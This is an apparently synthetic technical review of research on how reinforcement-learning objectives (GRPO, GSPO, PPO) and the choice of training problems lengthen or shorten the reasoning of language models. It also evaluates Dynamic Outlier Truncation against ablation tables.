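Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to whether correct or wrong responses dominate the update. They argue that clipping in GSPO removes more wrong responses than correct ones. This gives correct responses more influence, and the division favours brevity among them. They expect the division to matter little in GRPO, where correct and wrong responses roughly balance. This explanation is consistent with the weights calculated above, but the experiments didn't vary the clipping separately.

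Another ablation found longer responses without the division. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced the usual GRPO loss with one that gives tokens in long and short responses equal weight. Average length on AIME 2024 rose from 5,151 tokens to 6,334, and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%.

These results are evidence against treating the length division as a general cause of long reasoning. They also weaken the stronger claim in *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) that giving every token equal credit is the primary driver of longer responses. GSPO gives tokens equal credit and still shortened responses.

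### The argument for PPO

Fatemi and colleagues derive a preference for length in PPO, which doesn't give all tokens the same advantage. PPO's second network, the value network, predicts the reward from each point in a response. Let R be the difference between the final reward and the last prediction before it. If the earlier predictions hardly change from token to token, the last token has an advantage of R, the one before it λR, the one before that λ²R, and so on. With the common setting λ = 0.95, these add up to about 20R in any long response. Dividing by the number of tokens T gives an average loss of roughly

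$$L \approx -\frac{R}{(1-\lambda)\,T}$$

For a wrong response with R = −1, the loss is 0.02 at 1,000 tokens and 0.002 at 10,000. For a correct response with R = +1, the loss is −0.02 and −0.002 at the same lengths. Training minimises the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

The T in the formula comes from averaging over the response, the same division by length that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in PPO code. Without this division, the approximate loss would not depend on length.

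A lower loss for longer responses also doesn't necessarily make the model write longer ones, because the optimiser changes token probabilities and can't reduce the loss on a response it has already sampled by adding tokens to it. The approximation is also fragile, because at 10,000 tokens, changes of just 0.0001 per token in the value network's predictions could add up to as much as the term in the formula.

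For GRPO, Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu, Chen and colleagues consider only the growing denominator, although a longer response also adds terms to the sum in the numerator. They focus instead on the token that ends a response. A negative advantage makes the policy less likely to stop at that point, and a positive advantage makes it more likely to. This would be true even without the division by length. But if correct and wrong responses tend to end at similar points, these effects should largely cancel.

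In their most direct experiment, they trained R1-Distill-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. The loss fell as responses got longer, but the formula predicts this whatever makes the responses grow, so the correlation doesn't show why they grew. The growth itself is more informative because long responses earned no more than short ones. At least here, the policy did not need successful reasoning to learn to write more.

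GRPO had the opposite result on unsolvable problems. All the advantages were zero, so only the KL penalty affected training, and responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues think this happened because shorter responses incur a smaller penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes a similar pressure in PPO, where the KL penalty adds up over tokens, and counters it with a bonus for length. Whether repeated failure makes responses longer or shorter therefore depends on the algorithm and the penalty.

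### The choice of training problems

Fatemi and colleagues expect responses to get shorter when the policy is trained on problems it sometimes solves. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B on three sets of four AIME problems, with initial success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%. Under both PPO and GRPO, responses shortened as accuracy rose.

They then trained two R1-Distill models with PPO on only eight problems from the MATH dataset. Each cell gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

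| | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2%, 4,842 | 81.0%, 1,965 | 92.9%, 3,718 | 90.3%, 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5%, 12,104 | 30.0%, 6,752 | 53.3%, 10,510 | 51.7%, 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6%, 7,847 | 69.4%, 2,936 | 89.4%, 5,674 | 88.1%, 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6%, 2,597 | 53.1%, 821 | 50.7%, 1,093 | 58.1%, 701 |

Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved or improved, but the improvement comes entirely from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Every maths score fell by one to three points. The reward also somewhat favoured brevity. A wrong boxed answer earned −0.5 and a response with no boxed answer earned −1, so a response that was cut off before its boxed answer scored lower than one that finished with a wrong answer.

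Liu, Yin and colleagues changed the training data on a larger scale. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GSPO on ViRL39K, a collection of questions about charts, diagrams and science, its responses became much shorter. When they trained the same starting model on ViRL39K plus DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of maths problems, its responses grew longer. The researchers attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning that the maths problems require. Difficulty is a plausible reason, but the datasets also differ in subject and format. For example, the maths problems have no pictures, so the researchers attached a blank image to each.

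The objective also affected these results. Training on ViRL39K alone did not cause the collapse with LUSPO. On the combined dataset, LUSPO's responses were consistently longer than GSPO's.

Hard problems can also lengthen responses for a good reason, if solving them takes more reasoning. But this doesn't explain why a policy would write more on problems it can already solve.

### When habits from hard problems spread to easy ones

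Wu and colleagues selected problems that a model already solved in every sampled attempt at the start of GRPO training. With no KL penalty, such a problem contributes nothing to the update because every response has an advantage of zero. Responses to these problems still grew longer as training continued, an effect they call length shift.

The policy might later have stopped fully solving some of the training problems, which would then have contributed to updates again. But responses also grew longer on easy test problems, which the policy never trained on, so training on other problems must have changed how it answered these.

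Under the proposed mechanism, training on hard problems teaches the policy to hesitate and check more, and it then does the same on easy ones. Wu and colleagues counted "reasoning words" such as "wait", "however" and "verify" during training. The counts rose both on problems the model always solved and on those it solved less than 60% of the time, with a larger rise on the harder problems. The researchers argue that each such word tends to begin another stretch of reasoning.

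The word counts are weaker evidence than the growth itself. The full word list includes "all", "if", "then" and "but", which become more frequent in almost any text as it gets longer, so a rising count doesn't show that more hesitation caused the extra length. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found words such as "wait" and "aha" in responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, so the habit existed before that reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's responses contain self-reflection more often than the base model's, but the researchers found that this reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

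Supervised training can also cause length shift. Starting from the same base model, Wu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning as a stand-in for training on reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. Responses to the easy problems again became longer. This training has no reward and no negative advantages, so neither is necessary for length shift. But the experiment doesn't show that training on hard examples made responses to easy problems longer, because a model may also copy long solutions to easy examples.

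### Truncating only the extreme cases

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), targets long responses to problems that the policy has solved. It samples 32 responses to each problem and acts only if all of them are correct. It then calculates a cutoff from their lengths,

$$T = \mu + 3\sigma$$

where μ is the group's mean length and σ the standard deviation. Any response at least 32 tokens over the cutoff loses everything after it, and the checker scores the shortened version again.

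For example, if the mean is 1,200 tokens and the standard deviation is 400, the cutoff is 2,400. A correct response of 3,000 tokens would lose its last 600, which probably include the final answer, so its reward would drop from 1 to 0. The group's rewards are then no longer all the same, so the group contributes to training again. If the other 31 responses are still correct, the shortened one gets a large negative advantage of −5.57 because it is the only failure, while each of the others gets +0.18.

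DOT shortened fewer than 0.5% of responses during training. Yet with a training limit of 4,096 tokens, R1-Distill-1.5B's average response on AIME 2024 fell from 15,498 tokens to 3,342, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. DOT probably didn't cause most of this change. The full training recipe also included a low token limit, a targeted KL penalty to keep the policy exploring, and a sampling method that replaced groups with no training signal. The table compares versions of this model on AIME 2024.

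| | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 15,498 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 40.3% | 9,430 |
| Full recipe without DOT, limit of 8,192 | 51.5% | 6,879 |
| Full recipe with DOT, limit of 8,192 | 52.2% | 5,151 |
| DOT on all groups, limit of 8,192 | 47.8% | 5,071 |
| DLER | 35.8% | 3,354 |
| Full recipe with DOT, limit of 4,096 | 43.1% | 3,342 |

At the 8,192-token limit, the recipe without DOT removed 8,619 tokens from the average response. DOT removed another 1,728, or 17% of the total reduction, with almost the same accuracy. It made more difference on AMC problems, where it shortened responses from 4,851 tokens to 3,140 and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.6%.

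DeepScaleR-Preview, an earlier model, was trained on the same problems with a token limit that increased from about 8,000 to 24,000. Its responses were longer, which suggests that the limit matters, but other training details also differed.

No comparable ablation separates DOT from the rest of the recipe at the 4,096-token limit. DLER, the earlier recipe that relies on truncation, reached almost the same length without DOT, so DOT isn't necessary for a reduction in length that large. The DOT model was 7.3 points more accurate, but the two models' training differed in too many ways to attribute that gain to DOT.

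The ablations support exempting difficult problems from DOT. When Wu and colleagues applied DOT to every group instead of only fully correct ones, length hardly changed but accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Lowering the cutoff to one or two standard deviations above the mean made training collapse.

### Larger and newer models

With a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the version with a 4,096-token limit lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 72.4% to 65.3% and on AIME 2025 from 56.0% to 52.5%. Average length on AIME 2024 fell from 10,299 tokens to 2,622. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 94%. The 8,192-token version scored 73.2% on AIME 2024, slightly better than the starting model, with an average length of 4,151 tokens.

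DOT leaves any group with a wrong answer untouched, while the tight limit also applies to hard problems, so the limit is more likely to have caused the loss. The smaller model may have had more to gain from further training, and that gain could have hidden a similar loss.

Qwen3-4B is a better test of whether the recipe targets easy problems, because one version had a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Average length fell by 58% on MATH-500 and by 20% on AIME 2024, with slightly higher accuracy on both. The larger cut on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, is consistent with the policy having mostly wasted tokens on easier problems. But there is no run without DOT for comparison, so DOT's contribution to this result is unknown.

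Training on maths also shortened responses in other areas. The 1.5-billion-parameter model with the 8,192-token limit used half as many tokens on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and its AlpacaEval responses shrank from 9,493 tokens to 2,812. Fatemi and colleagues also found that training on eight maths problems shortened answers to science questions. Changes in a policy's response length evidently transfer from one kind of problem to another, whether training makes responses longer or shorter.

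### How far the causes can be ranked

The shared policy is the best-supported explanation for why answers get longer on problems the model already solves, since the test problems in Wu and colleagues' experiment had no direct effect on training. But it only explains how longer answers spread across problems, not why they get longer in the first place.

The length division is less likely to be the original cause. Responses grew without it in the Dr. GRPO experiment, and supervised training lengthened easy answers without any reinforcement learning. The division also doesn't guarantee growth, since Wu and colleagues kept it and responses still became much shorter under a tight token limit.

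Many of these experiments start from R1-Distill-1.5B, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The length of its responses before the experiments therefore can't be a direct effect of GRPO updates to its own weights, although it may have picked up habits that R1 learned through reinforcement learning. Shortening its responses shows that these habits can be reversed, but not how R1 acquired them.

Changing the training problems can reverse the direction of length change, as it did in the GSPO runs on two datasets. Changing the loss can also reverse it, so it isn't clear that the problems matter more than the objective. To compare their effects, researchers would have to vary both from the same starting model, with a token limit high enough not to interfere, and measure length on easy problems not used in training. Liu, Yin and colleagues' runs with two objectives and two datasets come closest,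 but their token limit was only 4,096 and the datasets differed in more than difficulty.
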